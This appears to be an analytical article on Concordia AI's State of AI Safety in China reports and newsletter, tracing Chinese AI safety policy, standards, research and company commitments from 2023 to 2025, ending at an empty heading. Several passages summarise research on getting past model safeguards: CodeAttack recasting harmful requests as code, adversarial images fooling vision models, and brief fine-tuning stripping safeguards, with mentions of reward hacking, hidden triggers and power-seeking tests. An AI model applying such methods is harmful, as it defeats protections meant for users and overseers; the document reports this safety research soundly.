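# Concordia AI's State of AI Safety in China reports and the AI Safety in China newsletter

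## The newsletter's start and the first report, 2023

Concordia AI (安远AI) is a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety and governance. It writes and publishes two English-language series on what Chinese researchers, companies and officials do about the risks of AI. *AI Safety in China* is a Substack newsletter that began in 2023. *State of AI Safety in China* is a much longer report, with editions in October 2023, May 2024, July 2025 and July 2026. From autumn 2023, Concordia AI moved material between the two.

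Brian Tse, Concordia AI's founder and chief executive, was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before turning to AI, according to SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2023), a profile on a Singapore government site. Concordia AI advises on policy, tries to build technical safety research in China and promotes cooperation with other countries, so it takes part in the field it describes. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024), the report's second edition, states that Concordia AI is not affiliated with or funded by any government or political group. It also discloses consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and says this work was unrelated to making the report.

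They do not name the companies, so readers of a passage on Alibaba or Baidu cannot tell whether that company has been a Concordia AI client. This gap in the disclosure does not prove bias, and the first report is fairly critical of Chinese companies. Another tie is easier to trace. Zhou, Ng and Tse list among Concordia AI's activities a post as deputy chief expert on the safety committee of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a government-backed industry body. Both publications cover that committee.

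### Frontier AI, and safety as distinct from security

Both publications deal mainly with frontier AI. Zhou, Ng and Tse, who define the term most fully, sort AI systems by how general they are and how much harm they could do. The report covers the most capable general-purpose models, as well as narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering. It excludes AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It also excludes the language model GPT-3 but includes its successor, GPT-3.5. The UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, for which the UK government's *Frontier AI* served as a discussion paper, had the same focus.

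The Chinese term 人工智能安全 covers both AI safety, which means preventing broad harm from accidents and misuse, and AI security, which means protecting AI systems from attack. Concordia AI covers safety and leaves out autonomous weapons and the protection of model weights, training data and buildings. It includes some topics that belong to both, such as the use of AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the robustness of models against inputs that attackers design to fool them. When a Chinese document doesn't make clear which meaning is intended, Concordia AI translates the term as "safety/security".

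In October 2023 TC260, China's main standards committee for cybersecurity, published a draft standard on the 安全 (a word that covers both safety and security) of generative AI. It lists 31 risks in five categories, including content that violates socialist core values, discriminatory content and breaches of commercial rules. A company would have to check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, with 96% passing, and test the model on 1,000 questions, with 90% of the answers passing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* classes these requirements as content control, discrimination and privacy, not frontier AI safety. Counting every official use of 安全 would therefore greatly overstate how much China was doing about frontier risks.

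### The first issue

Issue 1 of the newsletter came out in the second half of August 2023 or soon after, since its latest item is a draft law of 15 August and issue 4's coverage starts on 20 September. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* states the newsletter's purpose as covering China's part in reducing AI risks, "particularly extreme risks from frontier AI models". Concordia AI planned an issue about every two weeks, each mostly covering the preceding fortnight, but the first went back three months to give new readers context. Issue 1 has sections on international governance, domestic governance, technical research and Concordia AI's own work.

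Most items give background, then content, then a paragraph headed "Implications". One example is the item on China's interim rules for generative AI, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, released on 13 July 2023. The background is that the CAC went from draft to final rules in three months, compared with nine for its earlier rules on synthetic media. The content section describes how the CAC dropped some of the draft's strictest demands, including that training data and generated content be "truthful and accurate" and that companies retrain a model within three months of a report that it had produced banned content. Under "Implications", Concordia AI judged that the rules did not address extreme risks such as losing control of advanced AI, but that China's algorithm registry and security assessments could help manage such risks later.

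In issue 1, the implications paragraphs, where the newsletter comments on the news, are cautious. China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, had told the Security Council that people must keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". At the same meeting Zeng Yi, an academic adviser to the Chinese government, warned of human extinction. Concordia AI took the two speeches as signs of awareness in the government and among elite experts, but wrote that it remained to be seen whether the Chinese government, "or any" other, was willing to act on extreme risks. It was equally cautious about a Peking University project to make reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) safer. RLHF trains a model towards the answers that people rate highly. The university group reported that its model beat a comparable one on safety measures, but Concordia AI wrote that it was unclear how promising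 the approach was.

### The report of October 2023

Concordia AI released the first State of AI Safety in China report on 23 October 2023. It runs to about 160 pages and covers six areas. Its authors knew of no earlier attempt to map AI safety in China as a whole.

The October edition's main finding on domestic governance extends a judgement from issue 1 to the whole system. China has strong tools for governing AI that it could use against frontier risks but does not. These tools are the algorithm registry and the safety/security reviews that some AI services must pass. Issue 1 had gone article by article through a model AI law that scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published on 15 August. Their draft would require a government permit for AI work on a "negative list" of risky uses, with preventing loss of control as one condition, and would make developers of foundation models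 accept a yearly outside report. The October edition cites an expert draft of this kind as a sign of how the registry could grow into licensing. This fairly reflects what some Chinese lawyers wanted, but it is weaker evidence of what the state would do because, as Concordia AI noted in issue 1, a government body would write the actual law.

The report also quotes a 2018 white paper from a Chinese standards institute, which called for regulating AI systems that might threaten human safety, and a 2019 TC260 paper that raised concerns about algorithms improving themselves. Even so, Concordia AI found that existing standards mostly addressed security and robustness.

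China had stepped up its efforts to promote international cooperation on AI. President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative five days before the report came out. Concordia AI concluded that the government cared about keeping AI under human control and out of the hands of extremists, but that successful cooperation depended on choosing the right forum, because China clearly preferred to discuss AI under the UN.

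The report counts at least thirteen notable labs that had released technical safety preprints over the previous year. Much of their work on steering models used variants of RLHF. Concordia AI rated the Chinese work on robustness as notable by international standards and found extensive research on interpretability (explaining what goes on inside a model), especially for computer vision. Evaluation was weaker, because the safety tests Chinese researchers had built for language models did not look for dangerous capabilities. One example is CValues, a benchmark from Alibaba and Beijing Jiaotong University that appeared in issue 1 of the newsletter. It scores models on how harmful their answers are and how responsibly they guide the user, and ChatGPT scored better than nine Chinese models on the harm measure. The count of thirteen labs deserves less weight than the description of their work,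 since the May 2024 edition used a much stricter rule for counting labs.

Expert opinion had shifted fastest. A few leading Chinese scientists had expressed fears about advanced AI as early as 2016, and the release of GPT-3 in 2020 drew in more academics, but the country's two main AI conferences still gave the topic no session of its own. Discussion of it became common in 2023. Several Chinese experts signed international open letters on frontier AI, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's conference covered the subject in depth. Concordia AI itself co-hosted a full day on safety and alignment at that conference in June, as it told readers of issue 1. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI also dates the change to 2023, and said on the Carnegie Council podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* that discussion took off after the launch of ChatGPT.

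Companies had done less, and the report calls their approach to governing their own frontier models largely passive. Many had published ethics principles from 2018 on, but these were general. Some described the safety training for their 2023 models, and the tests they disclosed mostly measured truthfulness and toxic language.

Concordia AI acknowledged that it had little evidence on public opinion. The available surveys were old, small, and often vaguely worded. They weakly suggested that the Chinese public expected more benefit than harm from AI. In one survey, the public and AI scholars saw existential risks in artificial general intelligence but still wanted it developed. Concordia AI inferred that they thought the risks could be controlled. That inference is weak, because people can want a technology if they think its benefits are worth a risk that nobody controls.

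Company self-governance and public opinion are also the areas that the newsletter did not regularly cover. Neither had a section in issue 1 or issue 4. News about companies appeared under other headings. For example, a speech by Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, on losing control of advanced AI appeared under international governance. Expert views had no section in issue 1 but had one by issue 4.

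### Issue 4 and the Bletchley Declaration

Concordia AI postponed Issue 4 of the newsletter because of the report's release, according to the issue's opening note, so it covers about six weeks instead of two. Three of its footnotes each cite particular pages of the report as a source for a section.

Pages 24–33 give background for the item on Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. Concordia AI called the Initiative the most comprehensive document China had issued on international AI governance and highlighted the parts relevant to frontier AI: preventing misuse by terrorists, testing systems according to their risk, and keeping AI under human control.

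The item on ethics reviews in Issue 4 comes from pages 15–17 of the report, whose summary had described the review system as still under construction. The issue gives the final terms, which the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other departments released in October, to take effect on 1 December. Institutions doing AI research in ethically sensitive fields must set up a review committee of at least seven people. Some applications need an outside expert review before development starts, including highly autonomous decision-making systems that pose risks to safety or health. Concordia AI pointed out that this category could cover a broad range of AI and that Chinese rules rarely apply to the research phase, but said the system's importance would depend on how strictly officials enforced it.

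The item from pages 63–66 concerns AIIA. In late September the alliance announced a committee on safety/security governance. On 8 October it announced a "Deep Alignment" project with CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, to produce a guide and testing tools for aligning AI with human values. The report describes companies as passive, with action of this kind by an industry association as the main exception. Concordia AI suggested in the newsletter that AIIA might become a place where Chinese companies agree on common commitments, as some American companies had. Concordia AI reports holding a post on the AIIA committee, so a reader might discount that hope a little.

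In these three items, Concordia AI rewrote sections of its long report as short news pieces, each ending with a judgement. The rest of issue 4 has no such footnotes, and some of it covers events after the report. On 30 October, a team of senior Chinese researchers released a survey of AI alignment, and the newsletter disclosed that three Concordia AI staff were co-authors. A Tianjin University survey released the same day covers tests for risky behaviour such as power-seeking. This is close to what the report had found missing, although surveying such tests falls short of running them on Chinese models.

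Other items support the report's praise for robustness research. A team under Zhu Jun of Tsinghua University altered images to mislead models that interpret them, and succeeded 22% of the time against Google's Bard, 45% against GPT-4V and 86% against Baidu's ERNIE Bot. Researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University and the University of California, Santa Barbara showed that training openly released models on 100 malicious examples for one hour on a single graphics processor could remove their safeguards while leaving them largely useful.

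The largest addition was the UK summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. China signed the Bletchley Declaration along with 27 other countries and the EU. The signatories resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to keep up a global dialogue on AI. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening plenary. People from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba, Tencent and Concordia AI also attended.

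The UK had convened this meeting outside the UN, nine days after Concordia AI wrote that cooperation with China depended on the right forum and that China wanted the UN. Concordia AI had described a preference, and the evidence from Bletchley mostly supports it, although the claim failed almost at once if read as a forecast that China would hold back elsewhere. Wu asked for a stronger voice for developing countries and cited the Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. A caption from the state news agency Xinhua in The New Times' *World Insights* lists promoting the Initiative among the delegation's activities, along with bilateral talks. Huang notes in *Beijing’s Vision of Global AI Governance* that announcing the Initiative two weeks before the summit helped China set the tone. China therefore used a meeting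 outside the UN to promote discussions within it. It also gave up little by signing, because supporting research and dialogue gives no authority to a rival institution.

The preference seems to concern where countries set up institutions, and much less where China is willing to talk. Later events fit this. Within weeks of the summit, China agreed to a dialogue on AI with the United States, and in May 2024 China and France spoke well of the Bletchley Declaration in a joint statement, as Zhou, Ng and Tse report. China also took part in France's 2025 summit, according to *AI Safety in China #19*. In issue 4, Concordia AI read the signing as a sign of China's appetite for global engagement. A few paragraphs later, it read the Initiative as making clear that discussions on an international institution belong under the UN. It did not compare the two or draw the distinction between talks and institutions.

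### Reception

Most of the available information about the first report's reception comes from Concordia AI itself. Tse shared the report with other people at the Bletchley summit. Zhou, Ng and Tse write that Concordia AI briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including Google DeepMind, the Tony Blair Institute and two Washington think tanks, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Strategic and International Studies. They also write that outlets including Politico and Sixth Tone covered it. By May 2024, the newsletter had over 700 subscribers in AI labs, governments, think tanks and the press.

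Sixth Tone, an English-language Chinese news site, cited the report for a clear rise in interest in AI safety over the previous year. It also quoted Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who writes the *ChinAI* newsletter. Ding saw "substantial progress" in China on the risks of more powerful systems and credited policy as well as labs and researchers, especially at Peking and Tsinghua universities. Ding's comments agree with the report's account of technical research, but they were about the field, not the report. According to Concordia AI, Ding recommended the first edition in *ChinAI*. In May 2024, Ding linked to the launch event for the second edition in the newsletter.

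## The May 2024 report and the newsletter's review of that year

Concordia AI published the second edition of its report on 14 May 2024, less than seven months after the first. Zhou, Ng and Tse say they issued an update so soon because the first edition got good feedback and much had happened in AI since October 2023. The new edition is a set of 107 slides covering the same six areas as the first, starting with technical research. It mostly reports what had changed since October, so it works better as a supplement to the first edition than as a replacement.

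### From the newsletter to the slides

Much of the edition's news had already appeared in the newsletter that spring. On 7 March, Foreign Minister Wang Yi answered a question about AI during the Two Sessions, the yearly meetings of China's legislature and its main political advisory body. He said countries must ensure that AI is a force for good; that it is safe, which includes human control, more predictable and interpretable systems, and risk assessment; and that it is fair, with an international institution under the UN to govern it. In *AI Safety in China #12*, Concordia AI called Wang's inclusion of safety a strong signal of government attention. It also reported his criticism of American technology policy and warned that tension between the two countries might prevent cooperation that would benefit both.

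Slide 41 of the edition lists the three principles in nearly the same words, next to Premier Li Qiang's January remarks at Davos about red lines for AI, but leaves out the criticism of the United States. Slide 55, on domestic governance, gives Wang's answer much less weight. It is one of only two mentions of safety that the report cites from around the Two Sessions, and the other was on a slide that a Beijing research institute presented to Premier Li. The report concludes that national leaders were interested in developing AI but showed little focus on safety. The two uses of Wang's answer are compatible, because China's diplomats could talk about AI safety abroad more than its leaders did at home. Issue 12 had hinted at this by calling the Two Sessions a mixed signal on AI.

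The same issue summarised a 26 January article by Zhang Ruiqing, who works for the Development Research Center, a think tank directly under China's cabinet. Zhang argued that large language models raise biological risks by making expert knowledge easier for people without training to get. Zhang also argued that biological design tools, which help scientists design things like proteins, could make an attack more harmful, perhaps by producing dangerous substances that don't depend on the ones governments already control. Concordia AI called the article one of the first in-depth analyses of the subject by a Chinese expert.

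Slide 89 mentions the article in one line, without Zhang's name or reasoning, beside two other items. The head of Tianjin University's biosafety centre had said it was important to train people to manage the risks of AI combined with synthetic biology, and a CAICT report had cited a UN advisory body on chemical and biological risks. Zhou, Ng and Tse conclude from these that several Chinese experts had begun to write about AI and biosecurity for the first time. They call the discussion nascent, which seems right, since only Zhang's article appears to examine the risk at any length. Issue 12 has the detail needed to check the claim.

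The edition also drew on the next two issues. *AI Safety in China #13* covered a UN General Assembly resolution on AI that the United States introduced and China co-sponsored, a statement by Chinese and Western experts on red lines for AI, and a new expert draft of a national AI law. *AI Safety in China #14* covered the science minister's views on AI and China's plans to work with African countries. All of these topics appear in the edition, and Concordia AI describes the UN resolution in nearly the same words in both places, as the minimum level of agreement among all countries.

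Issue 13 of the newsletter described CodeAttack, a method that gets around a model's safeguards by rewriting a harmful request as code. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on each of the eight models the researchers tried. The newsletter disclosed that two of the paper's authors had been Concordia AI fellows in 2023, but the report's slide on CodeAttack leaves this out. The omission is small, but someone who read only the slides would not learn that some of the research in the survey involved people from Concordia AI's own training programme.

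### The papers database

The edition's main new contribution is a database of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety, which Concordia AI continued to update. A paper or preprint must have come out since April 2023, have a substantial contribution from Chinese authors, and study a frontier model, which in practice means a large model or an AI model for scientific research. Zhou, Ng and Tse wanted a clearly defined set of papers that they could be confident about, and they acknowledge that requiring a frontier model excludes many papers on the safety of smaller models.

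They then sort the papers into research directions adapted from the work of Dan Hendrycks, an American AI safety researcher. Alignment covers what a model is inclined to do and how to make its actions good for society. Robustness is a separate direction, and systemic safety covers wider risks, such as cyberattacks, scientific misuse and deepfakes. The remaining papers fall under monitoring, which they split into evaluations for dangerous abilities, interpretability, and a leftover group that includes research on hidden triggers in models.

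Alignment had the most papers and interpretability had few. The first edition had found extensive Chinese work on interpretability, especially in computer vision, but the database excludes most of it by design. Zhou, Ng and Tse say this partly explains the low count.

Concordia AI calculates from the database that Chinese researchers put out about 6 papers a month over the first seven months and nearly 15 a month over the next six. This big rise is probably real, but the method could have inflated it in two ways. Once the newsletter began, Concordia AI's staff were regularly looking for such papers, so they may have missed more of the earlier ones. Also, researchers everywhere were moving from small models to large ones in 2023. A Chinese group that had always worked on robustness would enter the database when it switched to large models, even if it was no more interested in safety than before.

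The papers' topics are better evidence of a change. The first edition had found that Chinese safety tests for language models did not cover dangerous capabilities. By May 2024 Shanghai AI Laboratory had released SALAD-Bench, with more than 200 questions on subjects such as biological and chemical harm, malware and psychological manipulation. The Tianjin University group whose survey of such tests appeared in issue 4 now had its own test, OpenEval, which covers power-seeking, "self-awareness" and cooperation with other AI systems. Teams at Fudan University and ByteDance were working on unlearning, which tries to remove unwanted knowledge or behaviour from a trained model.

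In August 2024, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, also reported that Chinese scientists were stepping up research on frontier safety, much of it at top universities and relatively little at leading AI companies. The article gives no counts, so it supports the upward trend in Concordia AI's figures but not their size.

### From thirteen groups to eleven

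The report also uses the database to identify key research groups. It calls the last two or three people listed on each paper "anchor authors", on the assumption that they guided the work. A group counts as key if at least one member is an anchor author on three or more of the papers.

The first edition had listed 13 groups under a looser rule. Five dropped off the list because they had published too little relevant work since 2023. Two groups at Tsinghua University became one entry because Huang Minlie had led the relevant work at both. Four new groups brought the total to 11: ByteDance's Responsible AI team, a computer vision lab at Peking University, an AI security lab at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Tsinghua's natural language processing lab.

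Zhou, Ng and Tse attribute the fall to the stricter rule and write that the number of Chinese groups interested in AI safety had grown. Given the paper counts, they are probably right. But they did not apply the new rule to 2023, so nobody can infer growth or decline from the two totals.

"Chinese" is also a loose label here. The list includes Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company, and ByteDance, which is there because of work by researchers in the United States.

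To judge quality, Concordia AI checked whether the anchor authors had self-reported best-paper awards or nominations at nine top machine learning conferences. It also checked whether they appeared on a citation-based list, compiled by Stanford researchers, of the top 2% of scientists in each field. Six of the 11 groups had an anchor author with an award or nomination, seven had one on the citation list, and eight met at least one of the two criteria. Concordia AI infers that these groups' future safety research is likely to be good.

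They call the measures incomplete and lagging, which somewhat understates the problem. The citation data stop at the end of 2022, before any paper in the database came out. Both measures mostly reflect earlier work, much of it presumably on other subjects, and one distinguished professor is enough to qualify a whole group. The figures therefore show that established scientists had taken up AI safety, but not whether their safety papers were good. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, provided better evidence of quality, though for only one paper, when it listed a ByteDance paper on unlearning among the best machine learning safety papers of 2023.

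### Policy, companies and polls

There was less to report on policy, as China had issued no new binding rules on frontier AI in the previous six months. Companies kept registering chatbots and other generative AI products under the 2023 rules, with at least 117 registered by March. TC260 had finalised its generative AI standard in February. The final text mentions long-term risks such as deception, self-replication and help with making biological or chemical weapons, but requires no specific test for them.

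Meanwhile, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had revised its 2023 draft of a national AI law, and a team led by Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law had written another. Zhang's draft is less strict on developers. According to issue 13, it has no list of risky uses that need a permit, and it exempts free open-source models. But it would require yearly safety tests for "critical" systems, which include foundation models above an unspecified size, and would require developers of general AI to align it with human values. In May the cabinet listed the AI law as under preparation.

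Developers disclosed little testing for frontier risks, though they could have run tests without publishing them. Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek had described how they made new models safer, mainly by using RLHF to train them to follow people's intentions and avoid harmful content. Shanghai AI Laboratory also reported a way to reduce reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well in training without doing what its trainers wanted. Concordia AI had pointed out in issue 13 that the laboratory then tested the model mostly for performance, and the edition repeats the criticism. DeepSeek's paper on its V2 model discussed no safety benchmarks for alignment. Ant Group claimed that nearly 20% of its technical staff on large models worked on ethics, which Concordia AI had no way to verify.

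Concordia AI found only one new opinion poll. In it, 63% of respondents agreed that AI's continued development might lead to loss of control, but over two-thirds of the sample were under 35, and it was unclear what the pollsters meant by "loss of control".

### "2024 in Review"

The policy findings were soon out of date. In May 2024, Zhou, Ng and Tse wrote that top leaders were not publicly giving AI safety more priority. Two months later, the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets national goals roughly every five years, called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. The call appears in a passage on disasters, food and drug safety and biological threats, which Sheehan took to mean that the party was concerned about large-scale dangers to the public rather than content control. It was still unclear which dangers the party meant.

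Concordia AI also updated the edition through a talk and the newsletter. Ng (2024), in *AI Policy in China*, a talk based on the edition, added the plenum's decision and a speech by a senior official of the legislature, who seemed to prefer flexible use of existing rules and local trials to a quick national law. *AI Safety in China #17* refers readers to pages of both reports for background on TC260, then covers the committee's later work. In September, TC260 had published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists risks including the use of AI for biological weapons and cyberattacks and the possibility that AI becomes uncontrollable. Concordia AI noted that the framework's technical measures mostly do not address these risks. Issue #17 came out late because Concordia AI had been publishing a long analysis of AI safety evaluations in China.

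The next edition did not appear until July 2025. A review of 2024 in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) filled part of the gap early that year. It follows the structure of the reports but omits public opinion, one of their six areas. Concordia AI gives no reason, but the May edition had only one poll, a weak one, which suggests there was little to write about.

According to the review, Chinese output rose from about 7 frontier safety papers a month in 2023 to 18 a month in 2024. The rate was steady through 2024, and Concordia AI suggested that interest might have levelled off after rising sharply in the two years after ChatGPT's release. The May figures are consistent with this, since output had already reached nearly 15 papers a month by the spring. Interpretability papers were still a small part of the total, but their number and share had grown.

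The number of key research groups rose from 11 in May to 24 in December, and the number of private company labs among them rose from two to five. Concordia AI thought this could mean that more researchers were making frontier safety a main focus. But the count could also have risen because the database gets longer every month. If the three-paper rule applied to the whole database, a group whose professor had two papers in May needed only one more by December to be counted. The monthly averages imply that the database held roughly 130 papers by May and 270 by mid-December. The number of papers therefore about doubled and the number of groups slightly more than doubled, which could happen without any change in how many people were working on safety.

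Companies revealed so little about their internal safety practices that Concordia AI based the company section on public commitments, such as those 17 Chinese companies made in December 2024, along with industry bodies' projects and company leaders' opinions. This means the section is not comparable with the one in the May edition. The chief executive of Baichuan Intelligence, for example, had compared artificial general intelligence to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction. Such statements are evidence of what executives would say in public, but provide very little information about how anyone tested a model.

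Concordia AI deliberately limited the section on experts. For lack of data and space, it covers those who had expressed concern about frontier risks, and acknowledges that others held different views. It therefore can't show how common the concern was. It can also leave out part of what a single expert thinks. The May edition cites newspaper articles in which the computer scientist Gao Wen raised the risk of human extinction. At the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2024, according to Sheehan, Gao described artificial general intelligence as a distant possibility. Gao may well have believed both, but a survey of concerned experts would include only the warning about extinction.

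Concordia AI attempted one broader measure, the share of conference sessions on safety or governance. At WAIC, this share rose from 10 of 133 sessions in 2023 to 15 of 107 in 2024. Concordia AI classified sessions by keywords in their titles, including "law" and "ethics" as well as "safety", so the rise may have little to do with frontier risks. Under this rule, the 15 sessions would include a forum that Concordia AI ran itself.

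Each of the five sections ends with projections for 2025. They give no probabilities, and most are open questions or fairly safe bets, so they are more useful as a list of things to follow than as forecasts. Concordia AI expected research to keep up its 2024 pace, and perhaps to speed up if AI agents or AI for science drew more people in. It thought work on agents was likely to grow, since 17 papers from 2024 already had "agent" in their titles. It also expected more discussion of safety at the big technology conferences. On policy, it was certain that the government would act on the plenum's call for oversight, but did not know whether this would advance the national AI law or change the institutions in charge. Work on standards was already under way in January 2025, when TC260 published a draft list of standards it might develop, including some on loss of control and on the use of AI for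 cyberattacks.

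## The 2025 report and the issues around it

Concordia AI released the third edition of *State of AI Safety in China* at WAIC, which ran from 26 to 28 July 2025. It covers May 2024 to June 2025, continuing from the second edition. Concordia AI announced it in a single sentence near the end of the newsletter's *Special Edition* on the conference, in a list of reports it had released there alone or with partners. The newsletter had covered the same months as they happened, and its issues show how Concordia AI's judgements developed.

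Issues 19, 20 and 21 cover most of the first half of 2025. *AI Safety in China #19* covers January to March because, according to a note at the top, the French AI summit and other research projects delayed it. Concordia AI planned to publish monthly from then on, and the next two issues, mostly on April and May, fit that plan. The delay let Concordia AI describe, in one issue, both the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies made in December 2024 and CAICT's follow-up.

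### The company commitments

AIIA launched the commitments on 24 December 2024. The signatories included DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei. They promised to fund dedicated safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect data, secure their software and hardware, and be more open to outside oversight. They also promised to advance research on frontier safety, particularly for AI agents and embodied AI (AI in robots and other machines).

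CAICT then asked the companies to send details by 15 March, including how they organised their safety teams and what data they used for testing. It encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety frameworks. Concordia AI called the commitments the strongest collective position on safety that Chinese industry had taken, and thought CAICT's follow-up showed it was serious about carrying them out. Concordia AI did not mention in the item that it had a role on AIIA's safety committee, which it had disclosed in its May 2024 report.

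Issue 19 also compares the commitments with those from the Seoul summit of May 2024, which three Chinese companies had signed. The British and South Korean governments had used the Seoul text to seek agreement directly from developers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Both sets of commitments are voluntary and cover transparency and safety research, but the Seoul text puts more weight on defining thresholds for critical risks. This difference matters because a company could meet the Chinese commitments, as Concordia AI summarises them, without saying what test result would make it hold back a model.

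At WAIC the following July, after the report's cut-off, the organisers released a revised version of the commitments. The first five stayed the same. The sixth now also covers preventing risks in "frontier fields" and assessing the abuse of AI in high-risk scenarios. It no longer mentions agents or embodied AI, and it does not define the frontier risks. A new seventh commits companies to take part in international discussions on safety. Concordia AI saw slightly more focus on frontier safety in the revised version. But the sixth commitment may now be harder to check, because an outsider can look for published research on agents but can't easily tell whether a company has prevented an undefined risk.

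CAICT's request for details had produced brief summaries of 43 common practices, which CAICT and AIIA put on a new website. Concordia AI found the summaries fairly generic and wrote that they gave little insight into what any single company did. The result was weaker than issue 19 had led readers to expect, since the public still couldn't use the summaries to compare companies.

It is also unclear which companies signed the revised version. Concordia AI reports that the website listed ZTE, Vivo, Honor, Qi An-Xin and Sangfor in addition to the first 17 companies, which would make 22. DeepSeek was among the first 17, but Elmgren, Singer and Guest write in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that it was "conspicuously absent" from the second round. The two accounts could both be right if the 22 include original signatories that never endorsed the revised text. Concordia AI does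 not mention that any company was missing. DeepSeek's absence would matter more than the five additions, which mostly make phones, telecoms equipment or security products, because DeepSeek was one of China's leading developers of large models.

Signing a commitment is weak evidence that a company will keep it. According to AI Frontiers, compliance with the Seoul commitments was uneven worldwide, and none of the Chinese companies that signed them had fulfilled them.

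In April 2025, Alibaba published a chapter on safety with a Chinese standards institute. The chapter describes an in-house platform for attacking Alibaba's own models, a tool that generates attacks automatically, and filters for user questions and model answers. For common questions, Alibaba's systems can return answers that the company has approved in advance. In *AI Safety in China #20*, Concordia AI describes the publication as rare transparency from a major Chinese developer, but points out that the practices mostly serve compliance with Chinese rules and that the chapter does not discuss catastrophic risks.

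### What the standards test

Those rules are relevant to a wider dispute about what Chinese companies and officials mean by AI safety. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) urges caution about this belief and calls the December commitments a perfect example of "imagined convergence". The commitments' title uses the Chinese term 人工智能安全, which can refer to very different things.

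The newsletter contains good evidence for that caution. On 25 April 2025, China finalised three national standards on generative AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* explains that the main one again lists 31 risks, beginning with violations of core socialist values. Political content is therefore central to the tests, but they also cover many other risks.

The standards contain no tests for frontier risks. TC260's February 2024 technical document, on which the main standard builds, did mention some of these risks. The drafters removed that mention from the national standard, and the final version also omits it. Concordia AI noted the removal and concluded that the standards address risks from models already in use.

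These standards are officially only recommended and are due to take effect in November 2025. In practice companies have to follow them, because they must submit lists of keywords and test questions when they register a generative AI service. Companies had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, including 238 that year, according to Concordia AI's review of 2024. Registration is the part of the Chinese system that most clearly makes companies test models before release, and the tests cover content, discrimination and other domestic concerns.

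Plans for later standards gave more attention to frontier risks. TC260's January 2025 draft list includes a guide to building guardrails against loss of control, but Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was working on it. In March, a committee under the industry ministry published a draft plan with standards on interpretability, risk classification and the safe use of agents due in two to three years. Concordia AI found the short timetable promising. The evidence so far supports the China Media Project's caution about what companies must do now, while Concordia AI's more hopeful reading concerns rules that had not yet been written.

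This also affects how much weight to give a statistic from Concordia AI's chief executive. Tse wrote in a *Time* op-ed, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S*, that China had issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years combined. That shows a lot of activity, but the figure covers AI standards of every kind. It would include the three from April, which require no tests for loss of control or biological misuse.

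### The Politburo's study session

On the same day in April that China finalised the three standards, the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24 top officials, held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi Jinping called for breakthroughs in basic research, self-reliance in advanced chips and software, and support for the industry through tax policy, procurement and funding. He also said AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges". The official summary calls for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies.

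Concordia AI judged that most of the session's themes were old, but that it was one of the most specific discussions of safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document. In 2024, the Third Plenum had called only for oversight systems. Concordia AI thought the session might speed up new standards or regulations. Comparing the wording with earlier documents makes sense here because Chinese leaders repeat stock phrases, so a new one probably reflects a decision. But the summary mentions neither generative AI nor artificial general intelligence, so readers cannot tell which risks the monitoring is meant to detect.

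The session followed other moves to treat AI as a matter of public safety. In February, a revised national emergency plan listed AI safety among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. Three days later, another Politburo session, on building a safer China, grouped AI risks with disasters and food and drug safety. In May, the cabinet called for systems to oversee and evaluate AI safety in its first white paper on national security. Concordia AI covered these moves across all three issues, and noted in issue 21 that the white paper did not name specific types of AI risk.

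Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, who briefed the Politburo in April, is an expert in computer vision and had rarely spoken in public about large models. Concordia AI also saw this choice of lecturer as suggesting that the leaders were interested in AI broadly and not just in frontier models. At WAIC three months later, Zheng warned that AI that controls its own training could develop beyond what people can predict or control. The special edition calls this notable because Zheng had briefed the Politburo. The warning makes it more likely that the leaders heard about loss of control, but Zheng gave one slide to safety and governance at WAIC, and there is no public record of Zheng giving the same warning at the briefing.

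The newsletter's account is more careful than Tse's op-ed. Tse calls the session rare and cites its warning of "unprecedented" risks as evidence that safety has become a political priority. The paragraphs that Concordia AI republished leave out the long list of measures to promote AI and the "unprecedented development opportunities" that Xi mentioned alongside the risks. Tse also says the emergency plan lists AI safety alongside pandemics, whereas issue 19 names animal epidemics. Tse was trying to persuade American readers that China takes safety seriously, which it does to some extent, but issues 19 and 20 would give them a more accurate picture.

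### The AI law loses its place

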